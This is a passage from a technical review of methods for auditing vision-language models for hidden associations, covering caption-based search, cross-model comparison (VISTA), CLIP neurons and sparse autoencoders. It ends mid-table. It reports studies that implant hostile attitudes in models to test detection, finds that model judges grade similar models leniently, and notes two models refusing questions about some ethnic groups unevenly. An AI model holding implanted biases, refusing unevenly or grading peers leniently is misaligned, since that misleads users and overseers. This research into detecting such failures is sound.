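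By this measure, SPELUNKA did better than versions of Domino and RaVL adapted to work without labels, which averaged about 0.79 and 0.68 with 16 features. But it needed enough entities to do better, and with only two, its AUROC for jewellery was 0.56, below the adapted Domino's 0.61.

In a more direct test, the researchers turned half of a set of television photographs black-and-white and had CLIP rank the whole set for the query "expensive". None of the top 20 was black-and-white, which would happen about once in a million attempts if CLIP ignored colour. SPELUNKA correctly put "black-and-white" at the top of its list. When the researchers removed the part of the query's embedding that pointed towards "black-and-white", these pictures returned to roughly their normal share of the top results. This is good evidence that CLIP was responding to the lack of colour. But few associations would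 be as easy to find, since half of the pictures were black-and-white and the difference was obvious.

The method can find only what a captioner mentions. The fine-grained noise that misled the defect detector in Kauffmann and colleagues' study would probably not appear in any caption. The auditor also has to choose the query. SPELUNKA revealed AIMv2's link between "good" and smiling only because someone thought to ask about "good".

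### When the captioner is biased too

BLIP also learned from images and captions, so it may describe some people or places inaccurately. Parent and colleagues argue that such errors do not change the direction of the associations they find.

Let *p* be the true share of images that contain an entity. The captioner mentions the entity for a share α of the images that contain it, its detection rate, and for a share β of the images that do not, its false alarm rate. The share of captions that mention the entity is then

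$$q=\alpha p+\beta(1-p)=\beta+(\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

This applies to the top images and to the whole collection. Subtracting one from the other removes the first β:

$$q_{\text{top}}-q_{\text{all}}=(\alpha-\beta)(p_{\text{top}}-p_{\text{all}})$$

If the captioner is more likely to mention an entity when it is present than when it is absent, α − β is positive, and the observed difference has the same sign as the true one. This holds even if the rates vary between entities, with the captioner mentioning some far too often and others far too rarely.

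Suppose a captioning model detects 80% of smiles and reports a smile in 10% of the photographs without one. If people smile in 30% of the collection and 50% of the top images, the captions will mention smiling for 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 31% of the collection and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 45% of the top images. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14 but stays positive.

These are averages, and a real sample will deviate from them. Parent and colleagues prove that the sign is still correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the expected difference is larger than

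$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{k}+\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\log\tfrac{4}{\delta}}$$

where *k* is the number of top images and *n* the number in the collection. For the top 100 of 2,000 images and a probability of 95%, ε is about 0.15. Only two of the 15 shifts that the researchers compared across collections were that large. The bound is cautious, and bootstrapping gives a more realistic estimate of the sampling error, but with samples of this size the proof would not cover most of the findings.

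The proof also assumes that α and β are the same among the top images as in the whole collection. Suppose people smile in 30% of the images in both groups, so there is no association, and the detection rate is 80% in both. If the false alarm rate is 10% overall but 20% among the top images, the captions will mention smiling for 31% of the collection and for 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 38% of the top images. This 7-point difference is large enough to be reported, but it comes entirely from the difference in false alarm rates.

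Unequal error rates can also reverse a real difference. If people smiled in only 25% of the top images, the captions would mention smiling for 35% of them, so a true fall of 5 points would look like a rise of 4. Bootstrapping does not correct this, because it resamples the same captions with the same mistakes.

Error rates probably do differ in practice, because the top images for a query tend to resemble one another and models make more mistakes in some settings than in others. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) asked models whether particular objects were in a photograph. The published accuracy and recall scores imply that InternVL2.5, the most accurate model in the test, wrongly answered yes for about 0.4% of absent objects chosen at random and about 17% of absent objects that usually appear alongside something in the picture.

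*ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing photographs to remove one of two things that often go together, such as the wheels of a skateboard, and asking models about the missing one. The models answered direct questions correctly only 57.8% of the time on average.

Models also make such errors when they describe a picture without being asked a question about it. In Atabuzzaman and Thomas's tests, 58% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned at least one object that was not in the picture. BLIP can also pick up a skew from its training data. In *See or Guess* (2024), researchers trained it on captions that mentioned men about five times as often as women, and it then described women as men in 283 of 2,034 test images.

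Errors are hardest to notice when they correlate with the audited model's own associations. Suppose a model ranks hospital pictures highly for "caring", and the captioner tends to label anyone in a nurse's uniform as a woman when the face is hidden. SPELUNKA could then report that the audited model links caring with women, even if women were no more common among the top images than among the other images.

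Parent and colleagues checked their captions for types of jewellery and happy faces, which people had already labelled, and the frequencies in the captions closely followed the true ones. Two other captioners, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, gave similar results. Better captioners should help further, since *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that newer multimodal models make fewer errors of every type it examined when describing scenes. But an unanticipated association will often involve something nobody has labelled, so the captions can't be checked this way. The 14 matching signs do not rule out captioning errors either, because a captioner can make the same mistakes on both collections.

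A simple remedy is to have people check a sample of captions from the top images and another from the rest, and estimate α and β separately for each. They would need to do this only for the associations the program reports. Girrbach and colleagues made a related check by repeating their analysis of tone and crime-related words on model-written captions for LAION-400M.

### Comparing several models' answers

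Generative vision-language models answer in sentences, so they do not produce a ranking that an auditor could compare with the whole collection. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) instead compares the models with one another, looking for a model that keeps giving the same answer to a question about a picture when other models answer differently.

The researchers chose 19 sensitive topics, including five ethnic groups, four companies, feminism and immigration policy. For each topic, they made ten pictures with an image generator and wrote ten neutral questions, such as "What is this brand known for?" Six models answered every question about every picture ten times. A language model then compared the answers to each question in pairs and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other.

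Let *P*<sub>j</sub> be the share of a model's *k* answers that fall into group *j*. The first measure, which Liao and colleagues call confidence, is high if the answers are uniform:

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{-\sum_j P_j\log P_j}{\log k}\right)+\frac{1}{2}\max_j P_j$$

The sum is the entropy of the answers. If all ten fall into one group, the entropy is 0 and the confidence is 1. If all ten differ, the entropy is log 10 and the confidence is 0.05.

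The second measure, divergence, compares the model's distribution of answers *P* with the average distribution *Q* of the other five models. If *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, then

$$\text{divergence}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2\log 2}\left(\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\sum_j Q_j\log\frac{Q_j}{M_j}\right)}$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no group in common. Multiplying the two measures gives a suspicion score, and VISTA flags scores of at least 0.6.

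If a model describes a company as exploitative in all ten answers, its confidence is 1. VISTA flags the case if 20% of the other models' answers fall into the same group, which gives a divergence of 0.78, but not if 80% do, which gives 0.33.

To test VISTA on known cases, Liao and colleagues implanted negative attitudes in models, an approach that the benchmark AuditBench also uses with language models. They fine-tuned separate copies of three models to criticise each of five companies, using 100 pictures with hostile answers per company. In the fine-tuned copies of LLaVA-1.5, the average share of negative answers about the target company rose from 7% to 85%, while answers about the other companies hardly changed. VISTA detected 14 of the 15 altered models. It also flagged 2 of 15 models fine-tuned on neutral answers and 1 of 15 unaltered models, so it was responding mostly to the attitude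 rather than to fine-tuning itself.

On the six original models, VISTA flagged 142 cases, or 1.2% of all combinations of a model, a picture and a question. Four people reviewed them and confirmed 137 by majority vote. LLaVA-NeXT accounted for 84 of the 142. It described McDonald's in terms of labour exploitation and damage to health in nearly every answer, and inferred personal qualities from people's faces and skin tone. The exact counts may be unreliable because some of the paper's tables contradict each other. For example, one counts a score above 0.8 for a model whose highest score elsewhere is 0.62.

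VISTA also found that two of the six models it tested refused questions about some groups more often than others. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the questions about pictures of Asian people and 49.1% of those about pictures of Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. The other four models almost never refused. VISTA used only ten pictures per group, but both models also refused unevenly when the test was repeated with real photographs.

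An auditor who reads only the answers could easily miss this pattern, since each refusal looks reasonable by itself. Liao and colleagues call the pattern previously unreported, although *Refusal as Silence* (2024) had already examined gendered disparities in how such models respond.

### What the compared models share

VISTA misses any association that most of the compared models share. For example, all six models gave moderately negative answers about government surveillance, and their suspicion scores were low. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend the method for choosing cases to review, not for finding every bias.

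VISTA can miss an association if enough models share it. Under the formula, a model whose answers all fall into one group scores 0.6 or more only if less than about 44% of the other models' answers are in that group. Suppose four of the six models always give the same prejudiced answer and the other two always give the same fair one. Each prejudiced model agrees with three of the other five, or 60%, so VISTA does not flag it. Each fair model agrees with only one of the other five, or 20%, so VISTA flags both fair models.

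Comparing models may miss associations that come from public collections. If the web links two things, most models trained on it may learn the link, so the comparison will show nothing unusual. Comparison works better when a company has fine-tuned its model on unusual data, because that model will stand out from the others.

Different vision-language models already make similar mistakes. The six models in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* tended to ignore alterations to the same pictures, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models. The correlation was higher within model families, but it was still 0.37 between models from different families.

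Research on language models gives more detail, although it does not test associations between images and text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

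Models from different companies also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, while the usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. An auditor who adds a model from another company therefore gets a less independent second opinion than it may seem.

Models can also grade similar models too leniently. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was 10 percentage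 points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

VISTA's judge has an easier task, because it decides only whether two answers mean the same thing. It agreed with people on 90.5% of a sample of pairs, and replacing it with either of two other judges changed the number of flagged cases by no more than four. This makes the grouping fairly trustworthy, but it does not help find an association that all six audited models share. To find one, the auditor needs a standard that does not come from similar models, such as human labels or pictures that differ only in the feature under test.

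Even a perfect comparison of answers would miss some associations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined what models represent internally when a picture leaves a person's gender unclear. For some occupations, such as babysitter, the internal activity leaned towards "female" while the model answered "male". An audit of the answers would record only the association with "male", but the association with "female" could still affect an image search or a hiring tool that uses the model's embeddings directly.

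## Finding the concepts represented inside a model

An auditor who has a model's weights can record its internal activity on millions of images and look for patterns without naming an association in advance. She may find one that the model's answers do not reveal. But according to the fourth premise of the argument that no complete account exists, an auditor using such methods sees only part of what is in a model and can misread it. These limits are more serious for some methods than others. In 2021 researchers mostly studied one neuron at a time, while newer methods look for patterns spread over many neurons.

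### What neurons in CLIP respond to

For each input, a neuron produces one number, called its activation. Goh and colleagues used two tools to find out what the neurons in one version of CLIP's image encoder respond to. With feature visualisation, a program changes the pixels of an image step by step to make a neuron's activation as high as possible. The researchers also ran a large set of pictures through the model and looked at the ones that activated the neuron most.

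OpenAI's researchers found that many neurons in CLIP respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. OpenAI compared it to a neuron found in a human patient, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Other neurons in CLIP respond to emotions, art styles, famous people or the number of objects in a picture. Some respond to parts of the world. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, these neurons responded to the right region when the researchers showed CLIP a map without labels.

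The researchers also found other harmful associations. Besides the "Middle East" neuron linked with terrorism, they found an "immigration" neuron that responded to Latin America and a neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues note that language models had shown similar biases before, and that CLIP's image encoder seems to have acquired them by training on captions. The researchers came across these links while looking at what neurons do, so they did not have to suspect them beforehand.

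The pictures that activate a neuron most can give a misleading impression of it, though. Nick Cammarata, who labelled more than 1,500 images for the study, found that a neuron sometimes responds differently at medium activation than at high activation, which someone looking only at the top pictures would miss. A neuron's response to a subject also does not show whether the model uses that neuron when it matches a picture with a caption.

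### Why single neurons are not enough

When a neuron in CLIP responds to two things, it is hard to tell whether CLIP has learned that they belong together or the neuron represents two unrelated concepts. Researchers call a neuron that represents several unrelated concepts polysemantic.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) found that such neurons are common in another version of the model. It traced each neuron's contribution through the rest of the network to the final embedding, and described that contribution as a weighted sum of the embeddings of a few words. For one neuron, the words with the largest weights were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". For another, they were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". The second neuron's words could all come from captions of winter pictures, so it may reflect a real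 association. We can't tell from the words alone whether the first neuron represents expensive vehicles or happens to be used for both ships and cars.

Even an accidental mixture of concepts in a neuron can affect what the model does. Gandelsman and colleagues generated pictures containing things that shared neurons with the wrong category, and these pictures fooled CLIP at a significant rate.

A single concept can also be spread over many neurons. According to Gandelsman and colleagues, CLIP stores most information redundantly, so disabling one neuron has little effect. This could be why OpenAI never found a neuron for San Francisco.

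*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, uses text to describe attention heads, which are larger components of the network that combine information from different parts of a picture. CLIP's final embedding is largely the sum of the contributions of the heads in the last layers. The TextSpan algorithm collects one head's contributions for many images and compares them with the embeddings of a list of candidate descriptions. It picks the description that accounts for the most variation in the contributions, removes that variation, and repeats.

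Some heads have a clear theme. The descriptions for one include "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with five subjects" and "Image with a trio of friends", so it seems to register how many people are in a picture. Other heads have descriptions that are mostly about places. But another head's descriptions range from Samoa and the Colorado Rockies to "Urban nostalgia" and "A photo with the letter K". *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) points out that TextSpan can choose only from the list of descriptions it is given. It will therefore return descriptions even for a head that none of them fits.

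### How a sparse autoencoder works

One explanation for polysemantic neurons, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. The concepts rarely interfere much with one another because a space with 768 dimensions has room for many thousands of directions that are nearly at right angles, and a single picture contains only a few of the concepts.

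If it is right, researchers need to find the directions. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that they train on the recorded activity of the first. It rewrites each recorded list of numbers *v* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$v=b+\sum_{k=1}^{m}z_k d_k+\varepsilon$$

Here *b* is a fixed starting point, *d*<sub>k</sub> is the direction of feature *k*, *z*<sub>k</sub> is how strongly that feature is active in this picture, and ε is the error, the part of *v* that the sum fails to capture. The number of features *m* is usually several times the length of *v*. The encoder half of the network calculates the strengths from a list of weights *w*<sub>k</sub> for each feature,

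$$z_k=\max\big(0,\;w_k\cdot(v-b)\big)$$

and the decoder half adds up the directions. Training adjusts *b*, the weights and the directions to reduce

$$\|\varepsilon\|^2+\lambda\sum_{k}z_k$$

averaged over many pictures. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and the researcher chooses λ to set the balance between them. Many newer autoencoders replace the second term with a fixed rule called TopK, which keeps the *K* strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

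Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the dictionary has three features: "violin" with direction (0.6, 0.8), "dog" with (0.6, −0.8) and "snow" with (−1, 0). The first neuron is equally active for violins and dogs, so it is polysemantic. A violin also changes the activity of both neurons. Suppose a picture produces the activity (1.6, 1.3). To keep things simple, let *b* be zero and the encoder's weights equal the directions. The strength of "violin" is then 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1.3 = 2.0. The results for "dog" and "snow" are −0.08 and −1.6, which the encoder sets to zero.

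The decoder reconstructs the activity as 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). This leaves an error of (0.4, −0.3), whose squared length is 0.25. With λ at 0.1, the picture adds 0.25 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.45 to the loss. The autoencoder has correctly detected a violin. The error could be noise, or it could represent a red chair that has no entry in the dictionary.

The autoencoder needs no labels or list of concepts to look for, but it can learn only features that occur in the pictures it is trained on. Researchers often use ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs of objects and animals. A dictionary learned from it would be unlikely to have a feature for the lettering on an X-ray, even if the model under study represents such lettering. Some features also stop activating early in training, which makes them useless. A common remedy, used in *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026), is to train these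 "dead" features to reconstruct the error left by the other features.

### How clear the features are

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether features in CLIP are easier to interpret than neurons. They scored each feature or neuron by how similar the pictures that activate it are to one another, giving more weight to stronger activations. A score near 1 means the pictures are nearly alike. In every layer they tested, the highest neuron score was only 0.01, while the highest feature scores ranged from 0.57 to 1.00. Comparing only the highest scores could be misleading, but in the last layer about 90% of features beat the original neurons, even when the dictionary had no more features than the layer had neurons.

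The score also matches people's judgement fairly well. The researchers asked 71 people 1,000 questions, each about which of two sets of 16 pictures looked more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score on 79% of the questions. Agreement ranged from 56% for sets with similar scores to 94% for sets with very different scores.

However, a separate image model, DINOv2, measures how similar two pictures are. It learned from images without captions, so it may not rate a photograph of a spider and the written word "spider" as similar. A feature like the Spider-Man neuron could then get a low score despite having a clear meaning, as could a feature that links a region with terrorism. An auditor who examines only the highest-scoring features would mostly find things that look alike, such as the close-ups of koalas in one of the paper's examples.

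### Naming the features

The autoencoder returns numbered features without names. A person can look at the pictures that activate each feature most strongly, as Goh and colleagues did with neurons, but this takes too long for tens of thousands of features.

CLIP's features are easier to name because CLIP represents images and texts in the same space. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) names each feature after the entry in a large vocabulary whose CLIP embedding matches it best. Qin and colleagues run 98,619 words through the text encoder and check which ones activate a feature most. They took the words from WordNet, a dictionary database, and from a list of the 20,000 most common English words.

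Every feature gets a name this way, even if no word describes it. In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe a CLIP feature for which the pictures that activate it most all contain something ocean blue, and another that responds to repeating patterns of different shapes and colours. The captions that most activated the blue feature included ones about snow, a red leather belt and a drum, so a name based on them would have been wrong.

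A feature's name can also be too narrow or too broad. One of Qin and colleagues' features responds to pictures of British money, buildings and food, but the words that activate it most are mainly city names. Ro and colleagues point out that a feature called "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to fur. To tell these apart, they take two slightly shifted crops of the same picture and check whether the feature still responds to the same spot. If the response moves, the feature depends on the wider scene, not just on that spot.

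A fixed vocabulary causes a further problem in methods that skip the autoencoder and use the vocabulary as the dictionary, describing an embedding directly as a sum of words. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that such methods lose information when the chosen words do not match the concepts in the model. The vocabulary may have no word for an association that nobody anticipated.

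Other methods have one model caption the top pictures and a language model summarise the captions. These methods are not limited to a word list, but like SPELUNKA they depend on how complete and accurate the captions are.

### Features for images and features for text

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, and found that most features responded almost only to images or almost only to texts. Few responded to a concept in both forms, such as pictures of dogs and the word "dog".

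Papadimitriou and colleagues did, however, find many "bridges" between the two kinds of features. These are pairs of features that are active on matching images and captions and have similar directions.

Similar directions matter for associations too. Suppose an image's embedding is a sum of features with strengths *z*<sub>k</sub>, a text's embedding is a sum with strengths *y*<sub>l</sub>, and the fixed starting point and the errors are small enough to ignore. Before scaling, their match is

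$$\sum_k\sum_l z_k\,y_l\,(d_k\cdot d_l)$$

If a picture activates "violin" with strength 2, a text activates "concert hall" with strength 1, and the two features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, this pair adds 0.6 to the match between the picture and the text, even if the picture doesn't show a concert hall. The model can therefore associate two concepts without having a separate feature for the association, and an auditor who only reads a list of well-separated features could miss it. To find it, she would also have to compare pairs of features, and a dictionary of 50,000 features has about 1.25 billion pairs.

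Qin and colleagues avoid the split between image and text features by building sparsity into CLIP itself. Their model, Sparse CLIP, has embeddings of 55,296 numbers, or features, which is 72 times the usual length, and sets every negative number to zero. They train it on pairs of images and texts in the normal way. In the sparser of their two large models, an average image activates about 300 features, and most of these features respond to both images and text. Some are quite specific, such as one for the footballer David Beckham.

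The less sparse model was about as accurate as an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data, averaging 75.6% on six standard image-recognition tests compared with 75.1%, though it was slightly worse at finding the right picture for a caption. On a scale similar to the one Pach and colleagues used, the features of the sparser model scored 0.559, those of two published autoencoders about 0.52, and the pictures as a whole 0.485. The sparser model's advantage is consistent but not large, and the autoencoders had been trained on different models.

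Qin and colleagues also saved copies of the model during training, which let them watch features change. One feature responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham. Another shifted from eye make-up to conjunctivitis. It isn't clear whether such changes reflect learning or chance. The main drawback for an auditor is that the developer has to train the model this way from the start. Qin and colleagues say their findings about their sparse models do not directly carry over to existing versions of CLIP.

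### Features in a generative model

In a generative vision-language model, the language model processes pieces of the image, called patches, together with pieces of text. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained autoencoders on both the patches and the text in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so that images and text share one dictionary.

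The features were much clearer for text than for images. In one of the middle layers, an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.869 for text and 0.492 for images on a measure based on Pach and colleagues'. One feature for park benches, for instance, also responded to grass. That could be a flaw in the dictionary or an association the model has learned, since park benches usually stand near grass.

Liao, Yang and Wei treat such mixtures as flaws. They divide each picture into regions, using the model's attention and the distance between patches, and penalise features whose activity is spread over several of them. In that same layer, the average overlap between a feature's activity and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Some of that rise is to be expected, because the method trains features to fit the same regions used to measure the overlap. The share of features with matching meanings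 in images and text also rose, by 4.3% in an early layer, which is more independent evidence that the features became clearer.

To name the features, a vision-language model first describes the part of each picture that activates a feature, and a larger language model then summarises the descriptions and compares them with the texts that activate the same feature. In the early layer, this gave a usable summary for 98.8% of features, compared with 66.4% when one model did everything in one step, though a usable summary isn't always correct. The procedure also favours example pictures in which the activity is confined to one region. It would therefore pass over some pictures that an auditor looking for spurious correlations would want to see, such as one in which a feature for rice responds to a shelf of a similar colour.

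### How reliable the features are

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested whether features in image models have meanings that can be put into words. They divided each picture into a grid of 16 squares and had a model caption every square. A language model was given the captions and activations for five pictures that strongly activated a feature, and it proposed a meaning for that feature. It then used this explanation to predict the activations in ten more pictures, five of which were random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

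They tested three kinds of autoencoder on three image models and three sets of pictures. One kind penalises activity, another uses the TopK rule, and the third, matching pursuit, adds features one at a time, choosing whichever best accounts for what is left. Chiaburu and colleagues report these ranges:

| Kind of autoencoder | Share of features active | Variation reconstructed (R²) | Average score |
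|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | about 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | about 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

The autoencoders reconstructed the activity almost perfectly, but no average score reached 0.5. Several other measures of clarity, including Pach and colleagues' score, did not agree with this one or with each other. A researcher could therefore make the same dictionary look good or bad by choosing the measure.

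The low scores are partly due to how the features were found and tested. Two of the three kinds of autoencoder were hardly sparse, with a fifth of all features active at once in one and half in the other. The only sparse kind scored best. The captions also lose information, and a grid can cut an object into pieces that are hard to recognise. When 16 people did the same task for two features, "branches" and "water", they predicted the activations less well than the language model did. The model's scores for individual pictures had a correlation of 0.62 with the people's scores, but with only 14 pictures the true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.13 and 0.87.

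Most other doubts come from research on language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were active in one example out of 16 and others in only one out of 300,000. Three of the autoencoders reconstructed 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. All four found mainly the common features. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, but the other three still found almost none.

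Researchers then compared normal autoencoders with restricted ones on real language models. In one restricted version, each feature's direction started random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A language model could explain these features nearly as well as normal ones, with scores of 0.87 for the restricted features and 0.90 for the normal ones, where 0.5 is chance. The restricted features also worked about as well for editing facts in the model's answers.

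This result is less damning than it sounds, because the restriction still allows a lot of learning. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder. Still, the comparison shows that a good explanation score is weak evidence that the autoencoder found the concepts the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

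Two autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activity from the language model Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting values. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared. TopK autoencoders depended more on the starting values than those with a penalty, although TopK did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

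*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that an autoencoder that learns only by reconstruction can't reliably tell apart two features that always occur together in the data. If every violin in the pictures is in a concert hall, the autoencoder's dictionary may contain one feature for both, even if the model represents them separately. An auditor could then conclude that the model associates violins with concert halls, when the association comes from the pictures she used to train the autoencoder. She can check by running the model on pictures of violins in other places.

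### What the error leaves out

An autoencoder also leaves part of the activity unexplained. Pach and colleagues reconstructed 31.3% of the variation in CLIP's activity with one feature per picture, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50. Allowing more features per picture reduces the error but makes each feature less clear.

The model uses at least some of the information that an autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out. When Qin and colleagues replaced CLIP's activity with a published autoencoder's reconstruction, average accuracy on the standard tests fell only from 57.5% to 56.6%, but accuracy at telling flowers apart fell from 73.3% to 69.5%. This suggests that the reconstruction loses fine distinctions in particular. An auditor can tell from the drop in accuracy that information is missing, but not which information.

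Zhao and colleagues tested whether CLIP's embeddings contain any structure to find. Random noise looks the same from every direction, while real concepts should make some directions stand out. They rotated each embedding at random and checked whether those directions still stood out. For photographs they did not, but for images of pure noise the rotation made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the embeddings have real structure, though it does not show that any particular feature in a dictionary matches that structure or that the feature's name is right.

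### The case for using them anyway

The main defence of sparse autoencoders is that critics have tested them on the wrong tasks. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that most of the negative results come from tasks involving concepts the researcher already knew, such as detecting a given concept or changing a model's behaviour in a chosen way. Simpler methods often do these tasks better. Autoencoders are more useful when the researcher does not know what to look for, and the paper gives bias audits and searches for spurious correlations as examples.

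An auditor who already suspects that a model links a disease with lettering on X-rays can train a probe for the lettering and does not need a dictionary. If she has no suspicion, a dictionary gives her thousands of leads, and she can check each one against the pictures. If she does this herself, a wrong name or a low clarity score does little harm. A second autoencoder would have given her different leads, but this also matters less, since she can train several and combine the results.

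But there is still little evidence that autoencoders find hidden associations in image models. The features shown in these papers are mostly things like koalas, pencils, dogs and footballers. The clearest examples of harmful associations in CLIP still come from the 2021 study of single neurons. The defence also doesn't address Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, in which autoencoders had to discover features that weren't specified in advance. They mainly missed the rare ones, and an auditor is also unlikely to have thought of a concept that appears in only a few of her pictures.

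## Testing whether a model relies on a concept it represents

An autoencoder's dictionary can give an auditor thousands of features to investigate, but any one of them may not affect what the model does. CLIP might have a clear feature for red curtains that makes no difference to how it matches pictures with captions. To find out whether a feature matters, the auditor has to change its activity and see whether the output changes.

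A removal test, also called ablation, sets a feature's strength to zero, or to its average over many pictures, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. An insertion test adds the feature to a run where it was absent or weak. If a model relies on a feature when it matches pictures with "violinist", removing the feature should lower the match score and inserting it should raise the score.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) used removal tests on language models, deleting information such as a word's part of speech from their internal activity. It showed early on that a model may not use information that a probe can read. A review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), also describes cases in which models do use it.

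### Measuring a feature's contribution

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found a quick way to estimate the effect of removing each feature in CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the last main block of CLIP's image encoder. The autoencoder has 30,000 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once. Only a normalisation step and a projection separate that block's output from the final embedding.

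Let *y* be the cosine similarity of a picture and a text, and *z*<sub>k</sub> the strength of feature *k*. The feature's attribution is the amount by which *y* would fall if *z*<sub>k</sub> were zero, which the researchers estimate from the gradient:

$$R_k=y-y\big|_{z_k=0}\approx z_k\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_k}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the match changes when the feature becomes slightly stronger. If a feature has strength 4 and the match rises by 0.015 per unit of strength, its attribution is 4 × 0.015 = 0.06. The estimate assumes this rate stays the same as the feature's strength falls to zero.

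Write *x* and *t* for the embeddings of the picture and the text, and *p*<sub>k</sub> for the feature's direction after the normalisation and projection. If one small term in the normalisation is negligible, the estimate is proportional to

$$z_k\big[\cos(p_k,t)-y\cos(p_k,x)\big]$$

The first cosine measures how closely the feature points towards the text. The second appears because CLIP scales every embedding to the same length, so a strong feature makes the others' contributions smaller. Suppose the match is 0.25, and a feature has a cosine of 0.05 with the text and 0.4 with the picture. The bracket is then 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.4 = −0.05, so removing the feature would raise the match, however active it is.

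Dreyer and colleagues checked the estimates on 50 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes. When they removed the ten features with the highest attributions one by one, the match fell faster than when they removed active features at random. Ranking features by strength alone worked less well than ranking them by attribution. In the two largest models, some very active features appear to have contributed nothing to the match or lowered it.

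### Flagging unexpected features

The method also needs a measure of whether a feature is one that the text would lead us to expect. Dreyer and colleagues take the pictures that activate the feature most, average their embeddings into *e*<sub>k</sub>, and calculate

$$s_k(t)=\cos(e_k,t)-\cos(e_k,t_{\text{empty}})$$

where *t*<sub>empty</sub> is the embedding of an empty text. The embeddings in this formula come from a separate contrastive model, MobileCLIP-S2. The rule flags a feature if its attribution is above one threshold and its match score is below another.

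Here is how the rule would treat three invented features in a picture of a violinist, with the text "violinist" and thresholds of 0.02 for attribution and 0.05 for the match score:

| Feature | Strength × gradient | Attribution | Match with text − match with empty text | Match score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | 4 × 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.27 − 0.12 | 0.15 | No |
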